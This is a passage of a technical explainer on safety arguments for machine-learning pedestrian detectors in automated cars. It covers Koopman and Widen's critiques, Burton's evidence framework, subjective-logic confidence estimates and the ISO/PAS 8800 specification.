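Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, share the worry about unknown conditions. They argue that the dangers on public roads may have a "heavy tail", meaning very many different hazards, each very rare. If 10,000 different situations could each defeat a detector, and each occurred once in a billion kilometres, together they would occur once every 100,000 km. A test over 11.6 million km would include about 116 of them, nearly all different. Fixing them all would leave almost 99% of the risk, unless the fixes also helped with situations the engineers had not met. Koopman and Widen therefore doubt ISO 21448's assumption that a specification can be complete enough before release.

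Koopman and Widen's larger disagreement is with what the standards count as safety. By August 2023, the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Some of these cars had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, which reduced the risk of a crash but could also block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen say current definitions of safety are not mainly designed for this kind of harm, since the car hits nobody.

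They also question whether a low total risk is enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. A criterion based on total deaths would count that as an improvement. Burton's acceptance condition has a similar weakness because it averages over all inputs. If wheelchair users appear in 0.1% of inputs and the detector misses every one of them, it can still reach an AC of 99.8%. Burton notes that the guarantees may also require errors to be spread equally across different classes of input, which could prevent this.

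Koopman and Widen propose to define safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which would be an acceptable total risk. Others could limit the harm to particular groups or require the car to obey traffic law even where breaking it might reduce collisions. Burton and McDermid consider more causes of harm than ISO 21448 covers, but they keep the goal of a tolerable level of remaining risk. Koopman and Widen's definition fits the robotaxi incidents better, but someone has to decide whose constraints count. A developer could write some constraints, such as a separate limit on the miss rate for wheelchair users, into a safety contract. But a rule against blocking fire engines applies to the behaviour of the whole car, so a pedestrian detector's failure rate can't show that the car obeys it.

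## The evidence Burton would add, and what reached ISO/PAS 8800

Test results alone leave a detector's real failure rate uncertain, so Burton wants developers to find out why it fails as well as how often. He traces the causes from a gap in the data to a wrong output that no later check corrects, and developers can intervene at each step.

Burton names three causes of a model's weaknesses. First, people can check only a small part of what the model has learned. Second, they may not know its surroundings well enough to list everything that matters, and those surroundings can drift away from the training data, for example when electric scooters appear in a city after the engineers have collected their images. Third, the model can be a poor match for its task, as *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* explains. A small network may miss patterns that matter in a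 hard task, while a very large one may fit noise in an easy task.

Burton sets out in a table how each type of error in a pedestrian detector arises and what engineers can do about it. In the row on missed pedestrians, the model does not generalise to unfamiliar people or scenes because of an incomplete specification and too little human checking. The remedy during development is a balanced training set, which engineers assess by how much of the ODD the images cover. For example, four times of day, five kinds of road surface, and fog or no fog make 40 combinations, so a data set that includes 36 of them covers 90%.

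On the road, the remedy is to compare the detector's output with data from another sensor, such as a radar. The metric is diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that the comparison catches. If the detector misses one person in 100 and the radar catches 90% of those misses, one person in 1,000 still goes unnoticed. The same weakness can make the model misclassify an object, but the table lists no check on the road for that error, so training alone has to reduce its rate.

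### Four kinds of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case into measured failure rates, tests for particular weaknesses, checks during operation, and measures taken during design. He expects that any one of these alone will usually be unconvincing.

A measured failure rate is the most direct evidence, but as with road testing, it takes more testing to establish as the tolerable rate falls. It also doesn't show what caused the failures.

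Engineers can explain the failures behind that rate by testing for particular weaknesses. They can check whether errors occur singly or in long runs, and whether the detector works for every relevant class of person and scene. They can measure robustness by altering an image slightly, such as by adding simulated sensor noise, until the detector gives a wrong answer. They can also compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. About 80% of the detections given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

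A robustness score measures only how the detector responds to small changes in the images that engineers altered, so it does not show how the detector handles a different street. Burton therefore asks developers to show that the property they measure is clearly correlated with dangerous failures. He treats heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an output, mainly as support for other analyses.

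Checks during operation deal with errors that remain after training. The model can output an estimate of its uncertainty, or a monitor can flag images unlike the training data. Software can reject implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian who appears in one image and vanishes in the next. A second sensor can detect people the camera missed, and the car can slow down in bad weather.

When a detector misses a person, the error is harder to catch than a false alarm because the output contains nothing to examine. Burton therefore suggests it may be better to train a detector to miss fewer people, even if this causes some sporadic false alarms. That works only if the later checks filter out the false alarms, since braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a rear-end collision.

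Design measures, such as choosing a suitable type of model, setting criteria for the training data and narrowing the ODD, offer the least direct evidence. A carefully balanced data set shows that the engineers took care, but only tests can show whether the detector improved. If the tests are still unconvincing, the engineers change the design and repeat the cycle. Burton expects many applications will never reach a convincing argument unless their developers restrict where the system operates or how often it is available.

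He writes the combined argument as an inference:

for every property k: Eₖ ≥ VTₖ and OTₖ ≥ DCₖ ⇒ᵢₙ𝒹 1 − λ ≥ AC

Eₖ is the test result for a property such as robustness, and VTₖ is its validation target. OTₖ is the share of related errors that runtime checks catch, and DCₖ is the share they need to catch. If the results meet all the targets, engineers infer that the system's failure rate λ is low enough to satisfy the acceptance criterion AC.

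The small "ind" marks the inference as inductive, so the conclusion can be false even if every test result is correct. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible. The formula helps a reviewer see where the leap occurs, but someone still has to choose the properties and justify the targets. In 2022 Burton found no convincing consensus that machine learning could meet the safety requirements of modern automated systems. He argued that safety engineers had not said in enough detail what evidence they needed, while machine-learning researchers had concentrated on improving single properties. He asked researchers who propose a safety method to show that it also reduces the overall rate of dangerous failures.

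### Doubt about the argument itself

Assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument is complete and valid. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* identifies three sources of it. The context may be wrong, for example if the ODD description omits tunnels. The evidence may be unsound, for example if people labelled the test images carelessly. The reasoning may fail if good results on test images do not lead to good results on the road.

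The paper sorts these doubts into four levels, a scale also taken from Sheila Dow. Statistics can express the lower two, which are random variation and the limits of a sample. The third level concerns whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth whether anyone understands the structure that produced it. At the fourth level, people can do little more than rank their knowledge by judgement. The difference between the estimated and the real failure rate is especially sensitive to the upper two levels.

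There is also doubt about what happens when an assumption fails. A safety contract demands nothing of the model in that case, but the car still has to cope. Herd and colleagues therefore add a claim about resilience to the argument. Their starting point is the law of total probability:

P(G) = P(A) · P(G | A) + P(not A) · P(G | not A)

In an invented example, suppose the assumptions A hold 95% of the time, and the system meets its guarantees G in 99.5% of cases when they hold and 60% when they fail. The overall figure is then 97.5%. Raising the 60% to 90%, perhaps by detecting a dirty lens and switching the function off, lifts the overall figure to 99.0%. A check during operation can therefore improve the overall figure more than a slightly better model would.

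### A test result of 99.5% that may not be enough

Suppose a model passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, against a target of 98%. A check of 1,000 labels finds three wrong, and the claim that the data represent real conditions rests on the supplier's word, which the engineers rate as 99.5% reliable. Adjusting for both doubts lowers the estimate to 98.76%, which is still above the target, but the lower confidence bound is not.

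The calculation uses subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. The three always add up to 1. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the formulas. With r results in favour of a claim and s against it:

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty, u, is 1 when there are no results and shrinks as results accumulate. Engineers turn an opinion into a single estimate by adding half of the uncertainty to the belief. The half is a default for claims that are either true or false.

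Engineers then discount the test result by their trust in the data behind it. They multiply the belief and the disbelief from the tests by their belief in the labels, and then by their belief that the data is representative. The amount removed is added to the uncertainty. Here the supplier's assurance is treated as 99% belief and 1% uncertainty, which gives the estimate of 99.5%.

| Opinion about | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate |
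|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% |
| Labels | 0.99501 | 0.00299 | 0.00200 | 99.60% |
| Representativeness | 0.99000 | 0 | 0.01000 | 99.50% |
| **Test results after discounting** | **0.98009** | **0.00493** | **0.01499** | **98.76%** |

Multiplying the three measured percentages gives a close figure, 98.71%, but this method counts every doubtful result as a failure and provides no range. In subjective logic, a test with a wrong label is uninformative, because the model may have been right or wrong.

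The engineers ran 40,000 tests, but after discounting, the uncertainty is as large as it would be after about 131 tests with perfect data. The lower end of a 95% interval is about 96.3%, so the model misses the target. If the engineers were completely sure that the data were representative, the lower end would be about 98.2%, and the model would meet the target. The result therefore depends on how much they trust the supplier, which nobody has measured.

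Herd and Burton also tried the method on a real network they had trained to recognise German traffic signs. The network correctly identified 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. Allowing for the small sample, they put the lower bound on this rate at 95.6%, then lowered it to 94% to account for errors in the model's stated confidence. They describe these as bounds of 95% intervals, but 95.6% is the lower end of a 99% interval. The 95% interval starts at about 96.2%.

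They then assumed different values for how much of the ODD the data covered. The lower bound fell to 91% at 99% coverage and to 70% at 90% coverage. A developer could easily overlook a gap of that size in the data, especially if the list of relevant conditions is incomplete.

### Precise numbers from uncertain judgements

An obvious objection is that the arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. Burton concedes much of this. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* accepts that numerical confidence methods need reliable starting values, and are therefore "themselves subject to uncertainty and subjective judgement". Herd and Burton add that experiments must still establish how well their results match the real statistical uncertainty.

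Later work has the same difficulty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) examines a detector for traffic cones that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. The formulas give an uncertainty of only 0.0008. The method then adds uncertainty for what the engineers do not know about the quality of the data set, and the amount is a matter of judgement. There is also no settled way to combine such judgements across a whole safety case. Herd, Kelly and colleagues note in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) that the common notations for these arguments typically lack rules for deriving confidence.

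The objection is strong against using 98.76% as proof that a model is safe, but weaker against using the method to decide what to investigate next. In the example, another 40,000 tests from the same supplier would barely change the lower bound, while independent evidence that the data are representative could raise it above the target. This holds for a fairly wide range of guesses about the supplier.

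### When the function is simple

Burton has some evidence that a full safety argument is possible. In the 2021 study of chassis control, he and his co-authors examined a component that uses tyre sound to determine whether the road is dry. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls the resulting safety case "convincing and comprehensive", and attributes this to the simplicity of the function and the choice of model.

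The model was a form of learning vector quantization, which stores a few typical examples, called prototypes, for each class and assigns a new input to the class of the nearest prototype. Engineers can inspect the prototypes and measure how far an input lies from them. The team could therefore rely on properties of the model and its surroundings that it knew with high certainty. Some assurance uncertainty remained because the team's list of influences on the sound might have been incomplete.

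A deep network for detecting pedestrians has neither advantage. Its millions of weights do not correspond to typical pedestrians that an engineer could inspect, and its surroundings are far more varied. The chassis study shows that learning from data does not by itself rule out a sound safety case, but it gives little reason to expect one for a camera in city traffic. The 2023 paper reports significant debate about whether anyone can make a convincing argument for such complex functions. Developers can choose a model that people can inspect, as in the chassis study, but they may lose some of the performance that made deep learning attractive.

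### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Burton proposed that the first standards for machine learning in safety-critical systems, then in preparation, refer to a causal model of safety and to conditions for an effective argument. One of these standards was ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds.

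ISO/PAS 8800 covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs of an AI component, systematic errors or random hardware errors. It connects ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) without replacing either. For a pedestrian detector, developers still use ISO 26262 for a corrupted memory chip and ISO 21448 for the hazards of poor perception. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on the trained model and its data. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes the SOTIF approach as the basis of the specification.

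Much of the document follows Burton's argument. It calls for an assurance argument for the AI system, with safety requirements derived from the vehicle's needs. It also covers testing, measures during operation, and the analysis of errors and their causes. When engineers discover a weakness in testing or on the road, they can return to and revise the requirements, the data or the design. Burton led the writing, but an ISO specification is the work of a committee, so the similarity does not establish that each idea came from him.

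ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for data, in which developers set requirements for a data set, plan and build it, check it, and maintain it as conditions change. They also analyse how flaws in the data could lead to unsafe behaviour. For the detector, they could specify how many images should show people in fog, check the labels on a sample, and add images when a new kind of scooter becomes common. This gives assessors specific requirements and checks to examine, whereas ISO 26262 mainly offers methods for checking code.

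The specification sets no maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector and no universal level of ODD coverage. Developers must choose metrics and targets for their own system and defend them in the assurance argument. A single target would make little sense for both a slow shuttle and a car on a motorway, but this freedom also lets a weak argument look orderly. Three months before the specification was published, Herd and colleagues still saw no consensus in industry or research on which methods suffice to evaluate learned functions.

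ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a type of document that ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard requires. It lasts for three years, in this case until December 2027, and ISO can extend it once for up to three more. ISO then has to turn it into another type of document or withdraw it.
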